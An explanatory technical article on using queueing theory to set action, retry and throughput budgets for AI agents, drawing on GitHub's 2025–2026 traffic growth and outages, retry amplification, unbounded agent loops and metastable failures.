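# Setting action and throughput budgets for AI agents with queueing theory

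## Agents as a source of load

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. The agent reads files, queries databases and runs tests, and after each step it calls the model again to choose the next one. An action is any request that uses capacity in another system. An action budget is an enforced limit on how many actions an agent may take in a given period, run at the same time, or take in total.

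Operators set action and throughput budgets because retries can make an overload worse. When a busy service slows down, calls to it fail, callers try again, and the extra calls slow it further. Ordinary software has caused such failures for decades. Agents increase the risk because they make many calls per task, at any hour, and one person can run many of them.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps choose the limits. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang founded it in the early twentieth century to work out how many telephone lines an exchange needed. Later results in the field apply to a database or a model server with few changes.

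### GitHub's traffic in 2025 and 2026

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where software developers store code and collaborate on it, publishes traffic figures and monthly reports on its failures. These give an unusually open view of how agents affect a service built for use at human pace.

In October 2025 GitHub began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 its engineers had decided they needed to design for thirty times the scale at that time. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) attributes this mainly to a rapid change in how people build software, with agent-based work accelerating sharply from the second half of December 2025. By the time of that update, monthly activity had peaked at 1.4 billion commits (saved changes to code), 90 million merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change a project) and 20 million new repositories. Four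 months later, *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) put these figures at about 2.9 billion, 130 million and 24 million. Commits had roughly doubled while merged pull requests had grown by less than half, so the number of commits per merged pull request had risen from about 16 to about 22.

According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft, roughly six times the number in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. Those figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. Agents' drafts account for a little over half of the increase, and the rest came from people and older kinds of automation. GitHub also found that new repositories containing an agent configuration file averaged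 eight times as many commits as those without one, though busy projects may be more likely to adopt agents.

GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times the figure for September 2025. That implies up to 1.5 billion commits in September 2025, a level the other series had barely reached by the following April. The two series almost certainly count different things, so the difference between 2.9 billion and 7.38 billion is not one month's growth.

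GitHub bought hardware to match the load, adding more than 3 million processor cores by August and 4 million by late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

### What load broke and what it did not

GitHub failed often over the same period, reporting two to six incidents a month from October 2025 to March 2026 and ten in April (GitHub, 2026). Its explanations do not support blaming agents for all of these incidents.

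GitHub listed five incidents for December 2025. One was a spike of traffic, mostly to search pages. The others came from a misconfiguration, lost network packets, a database mismatch and a model service that had slowed down. GitHub (2026) described nine incidents for May 2026, and traffic clearly contributed to only one. On May 4, a database migration that had run for hours without trouble coincided with the weekly traffic peak, and together they used up the database's connections. The other eight included a database key that ran out of 32-bit numbers, a routing change that cut off a service, and an automated review system that suspended the account needed by GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other jobs whenever code changes.

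The two outages of February 9 are harder to classify. In its availability report for that month, GitHub (2026) attributed both to a configuration change that made a cache rewrite a large volume of user settings at once. GitHub gave a longer account the same day in *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*. Engineers had shortened the life of the cached settings from 12 hours to 2, and updates to two popular client applications had mistakenly increased their read traffic more than tenfold. The extra load was not apparent over a quiet weekend but became so on Monday, when users updated their applications, normal traffic peaked and GitHub released another model. Both accounts can be true, because a configuration change that is harmless at low load can cause an outage at high load. An investigator may reasonably name either the change or the load as the cause.

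August 2026 was different: GitHub (2026) traced three of five incidents to load or to missing headroom, and the other two to outside providers.

- On August 6 a routine software deployment briefly took some servers of GitHub Actions out of use. The remaining sites were so close to their limits that the shifted traffic overloaded them. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.
- On August 17 a new traffic peak pushed the load balancers of one data centre past their limits, and a component that should have scaled up did not. Logins failed across many services. Engineers relieved the load balancers at 16:36 UTC, but the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, did not fully recover until 21:02. A bug in the VS Code editor answered each failed request with several more, and raised that service's traffic from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000,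 according to Main Branch, a newsletter.
- On August 26 a burst of events reached a database that was already near its limit. GitHub had no automatic mechanism to slow the incoming work, so engineers set throttles by hand, at first slightly too high to protect the database.

In these four months, load or missing headroom contributed to seven of 25 incidents. GitHub's accounts of the seven do not identify agents as the immediate source of any overload. Agents are implicated indirectly, because they drove much of the growth that used up spare capacity, and without that capacity a deployment or a client bug that would once have passed unnoticed caused an outage. Growth does not excuse GitHub. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, citing an outside tracker that put GitHub's reliability at 86% in April, asked why AI load had broken GitHub and not other vendors. In August, GitHub conceded that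 it had failed to scale critical components before demand exceeded their capacity.

### How one session produces load

A session is one run of an agent on one task. In the simplest kind of session, the agent repeats a loop in which it calls the model, calls the tool requested in the model's answer, and adds the result to its record of the work. A task that takes 40 turns of the loop produces 40 model calls and up to 40 tool calls, one after another, whereas a question to a chatbot produces one model call.

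Many agents also make calls in parallel. An agent that needs to read 12 files can request them all at once instead of one at a time. The total number of requests is the same, but the traffic is burstier, so two agents with the same average request rate can put very different strain on a service.

Sub-agents multiply the number of calls a session makes, and the person who typed the request sees none of them. A main agent may split its task and start other agents on the parts, each running its own loop. If the main agent makes 20 calls and starts five sub-agents that make 20 calls each, the session makes 120 calls. If each sub-agent then starts five more that also make 20 calls each, the new layer adds another 500.

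The calls also grow heavier. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent must supply the history of the session each time. Suppose the first call carries c tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and every later call carries d more than the one before. Over n calls the model receives

nc + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

With c = 10,000 and d = 2,000, a session of 50 calls sends about 3 million tokens and a session of 100 calls sends about 11 million, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the input. Model providers reduce the computation by storing the part of the history they have already processed, though this takes up memory. Agents can also shorten their history during a session. Even so, a budget that counts only calls will underestimate the load from long sessions.

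Flores reported in *GitHub Weekly* that GitHub had paused new sign-ups for several Copilot plans and tightened usage limits because a handful of requests could now cost it more than the plan's price. Flores pointed to long sessions that run many agents in parallel.

Each call can create further work inside the service that receives it. One pull request on GitHub can touch a dozen systems, including Git storage, permission checks, search, notifications, caches and databases. The agent's operator counts the pull request as one action, but GitHub has to handle many operations, and the first component to fail may be one the agent never calls directly.

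### Load, capacity and Little's law

Five terms describe the state of a service under load. Offered load is the work callers send to it per unit of time, including retries. Capacity is the most work it can complete per unit of time. Utilisation, written ρ, is the work it receives divided by its capacity. Goodput is the rate at which it completes work in time to be useful to the caller. Headroom is capacity the operator leaves unused to absorb bursts, retries and failures.

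A code-search service that can complete 100 requests a second and receives 80 has a utilisation of 80% and headroom of 20 requests a second. If 10 of the 80 answers arrive after the agents have stopped waiting, goodput is 70 requests a second, although the service does the work of 80.

In August GitHub moved a third of its Actions jobs off a crowded cluster, which cut peak processor use in the cluster's cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimated that this would provide three months of headroom. If load grew as fast as GitHub's commits did between April and August, a component at 80% would be full in a little over five weeks, so GitHub evidently expected slower growth on that cluster.

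Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the load on a service to the amount of unfinished work inside it:

number in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system, or L = λW.

If agents send 50 calls a second to a model service and each call takes 4 seconds, then 200 calls are in progress on average. This is an example of Little's law. If λ calls arrive per second and each spends an average of W seconds in the system, then over a long period of T seconds, λT calls arrive and spend a total of λTW seconds there. Dividing by T gives an average of λW calls in progress. The law holds however irregular the arrivals are and however much the calls differ in length, as long as the averages settle down over time.

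If calls take 12 seconds instead of 4, the number in progress climbs from 200 to 600 with no increase in traffic, and each unfinished call holds memory and a connection. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) reconstructs how this happened at GitHub on October 5, 2026. A partial network failure cut some of the connections between the service that assigns Actions jobs and its databases. Calls waited for their timeouts instead of failing at once, so they piled up and exhausted the service's memory. GitHub shifted the jobs to a healthy region, which then buckled too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines did not start within five minutes.

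### Why waiting time climbs before a service is full

Little's law relates waiting to unfinished work but does not give the size of either. For that, queueing theory needs a model of the service. The simplest, which textbooks call M/M/1, has one server that handles calls in order of arrival. Calls arrive independently of one another at an average rate λ, and the server completes them at an average rate μ when busy, with exponentially distributed service times (many short calls and a few long ones). The mean time in the system, waiting included, is then

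W = 1/(μ − λ).

The formula follows from Little's law, L = λW. On average, a new call finds L calls ahead of it, and each call, including the new one, takes 1/μ seconds, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Substituting λW for L and solving for W gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

The table applies the model to a server that completes 10 calls a second, so a call with no queue ahead of it takes a tenth of a second. In the last two columns, callers give up after 2 seconds, but the server is not notified and still processes their calls.

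| Utilisation | Mean time in system | Mean number in progress | Calls that take over 2 seconds | Goodput per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 s | 1 | under 0.01% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 s | 4 | 2% | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 s | 9 | 14% | 7.8 |
| 95% | 2.0 s | 19 | 37% | 6.0 |

Raising utilization from 50% to 80% adds 0.3 seconds to the average call, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds a full second. Goodput peaks well before the server is full, so the server delivers less usable work at 95% than at 80%. The model leaves out retries, which would make the figures in the right-hand column worse.

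A service with many servers that share one queue stays fast until much closer to full than the model predicts, because a call waits only when every server is busy. Bursts, such as an agent's 12 parallel reads, make waits longer than the model predicts. The numbers in the table are therefore not accurate enough to use directly in a budget, but real services also slow down sharply as they near full load. In this model, GitHub's move from 98% to 80% utilization would have cut the mean response time from 50 times the service time to 5 times.

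### Open, closed and partly open workloads

The formula also assumes that λ stays the same however slow the service becomes. Whether it does depends on who sends the calls.

In an open workload, requests arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on how long the service takes to respond. For example, GitHub Actions receives events from millions of unrelated projects, at a rate that depends little on how fast GitHub processes them. If the rate exceeds capacity, the queue grows until the service refuses work or breaks. In a closed workload, a fixed number of callers each wait for an answer before sending the next call, so a slow service receives fewer calls. The number of calls in progress can never exceed the number of callers.

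Agents usually create a partly open workload, which falls between an open and a closed one. Within a session, each call starts only after the previous one finishes. New sessions start when a person types a request, a schedule fires or someone reports a bug, so they can keep arriving while a database is still recovering.

In an example workload, two sessions start every minute, and each makes 60 calls in sequence. Each call takes 2 seconds, and the agent spends 3 seconds between calls. A session therefore lasts 5 minutes, so on average ten sessions are in progress, and together they send 2 calls a second. If overload then slows the service so that each call takes 12 seconds, the ten sessions immediately drop to 0.67 calls a second, as a closed workload would. But sessions now last 15 minutes, and new ones still start at two a minute. After 15 minutes, 30 sessions are in progress, and they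 send 2 calls a second again. By Little's law, the service now has 24 calls in progress, up from 4.

Agents reduce the load on a service while they wait for responses, but only temporarily, and an operator who tests the service with a fixed pool of agents will see the reduction without seeing it end. Some deployments do behave like the test. If a company runs exactly ten agents, and each takes a new task from a list when it finishes the old one, the workload is closed and tasks wait in the list. Other deployments are more open, because their agents send calls in parallel or send a second request before the first has returned.

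### The kinds of action budget

Each kind of budget limits a different quantity in these calculations. An operator can cap:

- the rate, for example 60 actions a minute;
- the burst, for example ten actions back to back after a quiet spell;
- the number in progress, for example five unanswered calls per agent or 20 sessions per company;
- retries, for example one for every ten first attempts;
- total actions, for example 300 in a session, sub-agents included;
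- total cost, in tokens or money, per session or per day.

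## How one failed call becomes many

The amplification factor is the number of calls that reach a service for each intended call. It is 1 when every call succeeds the first time, and it rises when software retries failed calls. During GitHub's August 17 outage, the VS Code bug raised the factor at the token service to roughly 10.

### Retries by a single caller

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the caller retries at most R times. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability p, the third only if the first two fail, which has probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts per call is therefore

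1 + p + p² + … + p^R = (1 − p^(R+1))/(1 − p).

When every attempt fails, p is 1 and the sum is R + 1. The table gives the values for R = 3.

| Attempts that fail | Mean attempts per call | Calls that fail all four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.01% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.88 | 6% |
| 75% | 2.73 | 32% |
| 90% | 3.44 | 66% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 100% |

Retries seem worthwhile in the upper rows. At a failure rate of 10%, they add 11% to the traffic and cut lasting failures from one call in ten to one in ten thousand. In the bottom row, where every attempt fails, they quadruple the traffic without rescuing any calls.

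The formula assumes that failures are independent, so an attempt is no more likely to fail just after another failure. This assumption is reasonable for lost network packets but wrong for an overloaded service, where failures cluster in time. For example, if a service is unreachable 10% of the time, in stretches of several minutes, and otherwise works perfectly, a caller that makes up to four attempts within a few seconds either succeeds on the first or fails all four. Calls then average 1.3 attempts, instead of the 1.11 expected with independent failures, and every call made during an outage produces four attempts. One call in ten still fails for good.

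Retries also raise p. Suppose a service completes 100 calls a second and rejects the rest at random, while agents send it 120. Without retries, one call in six fails. If agents retry each failed call up to three times, the added calls cause more rejections, which cause more retries. The traffic settles only when the calls that eventually succeed match the capacity, so that 120 × (1 − p⁴) = 100. This gives p = 0.64 and 277 calls a second, compared with the 144 that the formula gives for p = 1/6. The retries more than double the traffic, but the service still completes only 100 calls a second. If rejecting calls also takes up capacity, goodput falls, and the overload can outlast its cause.

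Callers that fail at the same time tend to retry at the same time. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 agents in parallel against a simulated model provider. When the provider returned a momentary error, all 100 agents retried after the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's rate limit. This happened again at every later interval, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

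### Retries stacked in layers

A call usually passes through several layers of software, and any of them may retry it. When the lowest layer fails after k attempts, the layer above retries, which sets off k more. With k attempts at each of d layers, the worst case is k^d calls. For example, three attempts at each of five layers can produce 3⁵ = 243 calls.

In ordinary conditions, the mean number of calls is far below the worst case. Two layers of three attempts behave like one layer of nine, so if attempts fail independently with probability p, d layers of k attempts make an expected (1 − p^(k^d))/(1 − p) calls. For five layers of three attempts, that comes to 2 calls when half of all attempts fail, 10 when 90% fail and 91 when 99% fail. An operator who tests such a system by failing half its calls will measure an average of 2 calls per request and won't see that a request makes 243 when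 every attempt fails.

### Library, framework and model

An agent has at least three layers that can repeat a call. The lowest is the client library, which sends requests over the network. OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries retry several kinds of server error by default (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026, *Same Error, Different Recovery*).

The next layer up is the agent framework, which runs the loop and executes the tools. Google's Agent Development Kit offers a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, allows up to three retries by default for provider errors, rate limits and failed tools. Its published pseudocode stops after three attempts in total, whereas "three retries" in the table above means four attempts. The difference grows with each layer. Across five layers, four attempts at each give 1,024 calls,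 compared with 243 for three attempts.

The top layer is the model, which reads the error and chooses what to do next. It can repeat the call, change the arguments, try another tool or stop.

These layers do not share a count of attempts. After its last attempt, the library returns a single error, which may indicate that retries ran out but seldom how many there were. After its own last attempt, the framework adds one error message to the model's history. The framework calls the library as an ordinary function without passing it a count, so the library starts from zero each time, and the service receives requests with nothing to link them.

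Suppose an agent needs the status of an order from a database that is down. The library makes three attempts per call, and the framework calls the library up to three times. The model requests the order, tries again with slightly different arguments, and then tries a search tool that reads the same database. The model's history shows three failed tool calls, the framework's log shows nine failed library calls, and the database has received 27 requests. A budget of ten actions, counted in the model's history, would have seven left. If five sub-agents need the same order and each retries the same way, the database receives 135 requests.

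### Loops with no limit

Most frameworks limit how many turns an agent may take, but developers can switch the limit off or place it where it does not cover the loop that needs it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in 6,549 public Python agent projects. Their tool scans source code, without running it, for cycles that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents, and checks whether a firm limit covers each cycle. A language model filtered the candidates, and the researchers reviewed the remaining 74 by hand. They confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects.

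The most common kind of loop was a retry path with no cap on retries (17 loops). Another 16 loops let the model keep requesting tools with no cap on calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. The rest were mostly workflow cycles and messages that re-entered the agent.

The code in the LiteRAG project keeps asking a model for a plan until a parser accepts the answer, and it discards the parser's errors. When a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty answer, it adds an instruction to "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, so each retry sends a longer history than the last. Neither loop has a cap on retries or a time limit.

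The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. That figure measures how often developers leave out a limit, not how often agents run away. If a planner's model always returns a valid plan, its loop never repeats, even without a limit. The count is also incomplete, since Hou and colleagues found seven more loops among the alerts of two other detection methods, and their own tool covers only eight frameworks. Agents with high limits also pass their test. With the library and framework from the earlier example, an agent capped at 40 tool calls could still send 360 requests to a failing database.

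In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, driven by open models. With the Gemma 4 31B model in non-reasoning mode, the agent attempted 2,757 file edits on a set of data-analysis tasks, and 95.4% failed. Sessions averaged 109 turns, and the longest ran to 786. With reasoning switched on, the average was 18 turns. The researchers saw nothing as severe in their other combinations of model and task. The edits touched only local files, so the load fell on the model server, which received a new call after every failure.

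### How often models try again

The order database example assumes that the model keeps trying. Woo and colleagues tested what 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters do after an error, mainly to find out whether the form in which the error arrives changes the model's next action. The first study used six of the models and 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as flight or parcel lookups. In each scenario a call failed with an error that was temporary, fixable by changing an argument, or permanent.

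When a temporary error came back as the tool's result, as it usually does, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, repeated it in 98%. Two larger models, added later, did so in 32% and 42%. When the failed exchange was deleted and the error restated in a note within the user's message, all eight models repeated the call in at least 92% of cases. A developer who changes the format of error messages may therefore multiply an agent's retries unintentionally.

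Agents repeated failed calls more often in longer tasks. Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent against a data service that refused every request for lack of permission. With the Qwen3 8B model, the agent sent the service an average of 7.7 requests per run. In the short scenarios, the same model had never repeated a call after a temporary error and had always stopped after a permanent one. The coding result comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the low repetition rates in the short scenarios may not be typical of real sessions.

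Other experiments suggest that after a failed call, models more often switch to a different tool than call the same one again. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, examined what two open models from OpenAI did after 1,302 faulty tool calls. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) The agent next called a different tool in 57% of cases, called the same tool in 21%, and made no further calls in 22%. Agents made about as many tool calls per task with faults as without.

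How much this helps an overloaded service depends on whether the other tools use it too. Suppose a model behaved in these proportions after every failure during a long database outage, and each failed tool call sent the database nine requests, as in the earlier example. If the other tools used healthy services, the model would call the failing tool about 1.3 times in a row, sending the database about 11 requests. If every tool relied on the failed database, the model would make about 4.5 calls before stopping, sending about 41 requests.

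Few of the repeats are exact copies. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. In up to 22.2% of trials, the agent then called the same tool three or more times in a row, but it rarely used the same arguments throughout. A filter that blocks only identical calls would miss most of these repeats.

Whether a frontier model retries a failed call depends heavily on the wording of the error message. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on calls that hit a rate limit but would have succeeded on one more attempt. When the error message was "Wait before retrying.", the models recovered in 6% of trials and mostly ended their turn. When it named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%. When it said only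 "Operation failed.", they recovered in 59%, so a vague error from a struggling service drew a retry more often than not. These agents had no clock or terminal and could not wait. A coding agent can pause and try again, so the 6% figure probably does not apply to one.

In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which makes 15% of actions fail at random, GPT-5.4 eventually repeated 58.6% of the actions that had timed out. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) changed only the order of the possible actions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first.

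Assuming that agents always retry therefore gives a poor estimate of average traffic, though it is still the safe assumption for a hard limit. An operator who needs the average has to measure it with the actual model, tools and error messages. Even if the model never retries, the other two layers, the library and the framework, would still turn its single tool call in the order example into nine requests.

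### Failed attempts that stay in the context

A failed attempt normally remains in the history that the agent sends with every later call. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a simple model of the effect on whole tasks. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Each later attempt, made with a failure in view, succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

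1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang applied this to published results from Verdent, a coding agent, on a set of real software bugs. Verdent fixed 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have fixed 98.6%. Matching the observed 81.2% requires p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, to be 11.3%.

The match is weak evidence that seeing old failures hurt later attempts, because Yang solved for one unknown from one number. Bugs that defeat an agent once also tend to be hard, and would often defeat it again with a clean history. Figures in the same paper support this simpler explanation. An agent called USEagent, which started afresh each time, solved 33.2% of bugs at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. The same calculation gives a success rate of about 7% for its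 later attempts, even though it could not see its earlier failures.

For a budget, the low success rate matters more than its cause. With Verdent's figures, an agent that tried until it succeeded would average 3.1 attempts per task, compared with 1.3 if its attempts were independent.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how a recorded failure changes a model's next call. The six models tested were tiny, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When they chose among four candidate actions, their probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error had entered the history. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy. Replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

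Yang recommends clearing the history before a retry. In Gumaan's tests, that produced the most repetition, because the model saw the same history as before, and a model that always picks its most likely answer will then make the same call. Woo and colleagues found a related problem in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. It stopped after 95% of permanent errors when it received them in the usual way, but after only 2% when the researchers replaced the failed exchange with a note saying that retrying could not help. When they kept the exchange and added the same note in a new message, the model stopped every time. Deleting failures to save calls is therefore risky, at least with some models.

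Keeping failed calls in the session history makes every later call longer. In the earlier example of a 50-call session, ten extra failed calls raise the total input by about 40%, from about 3 million tokens to about 4.1 million. Yuan and colleagues found that a server able to store processed histories could reuse 85% to 99.5% of this input, which keeps the added computation small. But many long sessions at once can exceed the memory for stored histories, and the server must then discard some and process them again later. A slow database can therefore overload the model server too, because it keeps sessions open longer.

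## Overload that outlasts its cause

Most overloads end when the extra load does. Some continue for hours after traffic returns to normal, because the overload has created new work, such as retries, that keeps the service busy. An operator can wait out the first kind, but has to end the second by cutting the load further, adding capacity or stopping the cycle in which overload creates more work.

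### Plain overload, congestion collapse and metastable failure

In a plain overload, a service receives more work than it can complete, and the excess waits or fails while goodput stays near capacity. In a congestion collapse, goodput falls as offered load rises. This happened mildly in the single-server model above, where goodput dropped from 7.9 to 6.0 calls a second as utilisation rose from 80% to 95%. A metastable failure is degraded service that persists after its trigger, the event that caused it, has ended. A feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps it going.

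One incident can be both a congestion collapse and a metastable failure, because the first term describes how goodput responds to load and the second describes how a service behaves over time. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) defines a metastable failure as a congestion collapse that sustains itself.

| | While the extra load lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
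| Plain overload | Goodput stays near capacity | Service returns once the backlog clears |
| Congestion collapse | Goodput falls as load rises | Service may or may not return |
| Metastable failure | Goodput usually falls | Service stays degraded under normal load |

To test for a metastable failure, an operator removes the trigger, leaves the normal load in place and watches whether service returns. The test needs a time limit because a plain overload also leaves a backlog, which takes time to clear. If a service has capacity μ and normal load λ, both in calls per second, a backlog of S calls clears in S/(μ − λ) seconds. Suppose a service that completes 100 calls a second receives 120 a second for ten minutes, which leaves 12,000 calls waiting. With a normal load of 80 a second, the backlog clears in ten minutes. With a normal load of 95, it takes 40 minutes, and an engineer could mistake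 the delay for a metastable failure. If the service is still degraded long after the calculated time, something is adding to its work.

GitHub's outage of August 17 looks like a case of this, because the extra requests from the VS Code bug kept the token service overloaded for hours after engineers had relieved the load balancers.

### From Nagle's warning to a general pattern

John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, described congestion collapse in 1984. On a busy network, packets can take so long to arrive that the sending computers treat them as lost and send them again. The copies fill the network's buffers, which lengthens the delays and produces more copies. Nagle warned that this condition was stable, so a network that reached it would keep running in a degraded state.

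The Internet entered this kind of overload in October 1986. Throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40, according to a 1988 paper by Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory. The links still worked, but they mostly carried duplicate packets.

Engineers later met similar failures in databases, caches and web services, and called them retry storms, death spirals or cascading failures. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, grouped these as metastable failures and described them in one framework. In this framework, a system is stable if it recovers from any temporary overload, and vulnerable if it runs well but a large enough trigger could cause a failure that continues after the trigger is gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon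 Web Services (AWS), praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering and operations research. Nagle's description of a stable degraded network supports that objection.

Bronson and colleagues asserted that the pattern was common but did not count cases. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports, more than 600 according to Huang's (2022) slides, and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, where long queues used up memory, so the software spent more time reclaiming it, which made the queues even longer.

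Retries sustained more than half of the 21 incidents. The paper's text lists 11, and its table marks a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021. The triggers were more varied. About 45% of the incidents began with engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, about 35% involved a spike in load, and many had several triggers at once. A budget that only smooths out surges would therefore not have affected most of these triggers. Capping retries would have weakened the sustaining effect in about half the incidents, whatever the trigger.

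The counts cover only outages serious enough for a public report, so they do not show how common metastable failures are among all outages. Some reports gave so little detail that Huang and colleagues had to judge whether a sustaining effect was present. Metastable failures seem to make up a considerable share of the worst outages, as at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade fitted the pattern.

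### One base load, two outcomes

Retries can give a service two possible states at the same base load. Let λ be the rate of new calls, μ the capacity and k the largest number of attempts per call. Both states can exist when

λ < μ < kλ.

Suppose a database completes 100 requests a second and agents send 60 new calls a second. Each call makes up to three attempts, with a timeout of 5 seconds. The database queues up to 1,000 requests and processes them in order, including those whose callers have given up.

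In the healthy state, almost every call succeeds on the first attempt. The database receives 60 requests a second, its utilisation is 60%, and callers wait a small fraction of a second.

Now the agents send 160 calls a second for a minute. The queue grows by 60 requests a second, and after about eight seconds it holds 500, which take 5 seconds to process. From then on, calls time out and the agents retry them. When the surge ends, new calls drop back to 60 a second, a rate the database handled without trouble before. But each call now makes three attempts, so the database receives 180 requests a second and the queue stays full. A request that enters the queue waits 10 seconds, but its caller gives up after 5, so the database is constantly busy and its goodput is zero.

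The inequality is necessary for this kind of failure but does not guarantee it. If the database completed 100 useful answers a second, it would catch up with 60 new calls a second no matter how often the agents retried. It stays overloaded only because it spends its capacity on requests that have already timed out. This continues only while the queue is long enough that the wait exceeds the timeout.

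In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, a longer queue kept a server from recovering after a temporary overload. The server completed 10 requests a second and normally received 5, with a timeout of 5 seconds and up to five retries. The researchers raised the load to 15 a second for ten minutes and then lowered it to 5 again. With room for 35 requests in the queue, the server recovered, but with room for 150 it was still failing when the simulation ended half an hour later, even though the base load was half its capacity. A full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds to process, so callers still get their answers before the timeout, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

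### How much load is safe

The two-state condition also gives a load at which the stuck state cannot exist. If λ is below μ/k, the service can handle every call even when each makes all its attempts, so it recovers once the trigger is gone. Huang and colleagues proved a more general version:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ (largest load amplification × largest loss of capacity).

Load amplification is the factor by which overload multiplies incoming work, and loss of capacity is the factor by which it slows the service. If a server normally completes 100 requests a second, a long queue halves that rate, and calls make up to three attempts, the safe load is 100/(3 × 2), or about 17 a second.

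With two attempts per call and no loss of capacity, the safe zone ends at 50% utilisation, and with four attempts it ends at 25%. In the earlier example, an agent's need to look up one order produced 27 database requests, which would put the limit below 4%. If nothing caps the retries, no load is safe. Lowering the number of attempts is usually cheaper than leaving most of a database unused.

Few operators stay in the safe zone, and they have reasons not to. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache failed, the database would face ten times its capacity. In a slide presentation, Charapko (2024), who worked on both papers that established the framework, described a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, a normal load of 750 and a safe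 zone that ended at 500. Charapko treated running in the vulnerable zone as acceptable if operators understand their workloads and protect the weak components.

Within the vulnerable zone, the danger depends on the margin and on how long the trigger lasts. Callers retry only after a timeout, so a short trigger may end before the retries have built up. Huang and colleagues showed that a system recovers if amplification is still below the ratio of capacity to normal load when the trigger ends. That ratio is 1.67 at 60% utilisation but only 1.11 at 90%, which leaves engineers much less time to act.

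After a system has tipped, it stays overloaded even if the trigger is removed, so operators have to reduce the load, add capacity or change the policy that causes the amplification. In more than half the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers shed load, often without knowing how much they needed to shed.

### Predicting the stuck state

The formula for safe load uses worst cases, so it can give a larger cut in load than recovery needs. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) estimated recovery more closely with Markov chains, models in which a system moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state here is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. New calls and retries lengthen the queue, completed work shortens it, and a longer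 queue makes the next call more likely to time out.

Without retries, this is the M/M/1 queue from the first section, and it has no metastable state. If λ is below μ, a full queue drains in a time proportional to its length. With retries, the model has two regions. The system enters one or the other quickly but takes a very long time to cross between them, and Alvaro and colleagues define metastability by this separation of time scales. They also proved that even a stuck queue eventually drains in their model, so an operator needs to know whether that will take minutes or days.

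Their example server completes 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a timeout of 9 seconds and up to three retries. They raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after arrivals returned to 9.5, the queue was still full. When they instead held arrivals at 8 a second after the spike, the server recovered quickly.

The worst-case formula would have required a much deeper cut, to 10/4 = 2.5 requests a second. The difference is probably so large because this server was only just stuck in overload. A queue of about 100 requests takes 10 seconds to process, barely more than the timeout, so a slightly shorter queue was enough for answers to arrive in time again. In a service with a longer queue, a cut of the same size might not help. The formula gives a load that is always safe, and a model fitted to the service can show how much more load it can safely handle.

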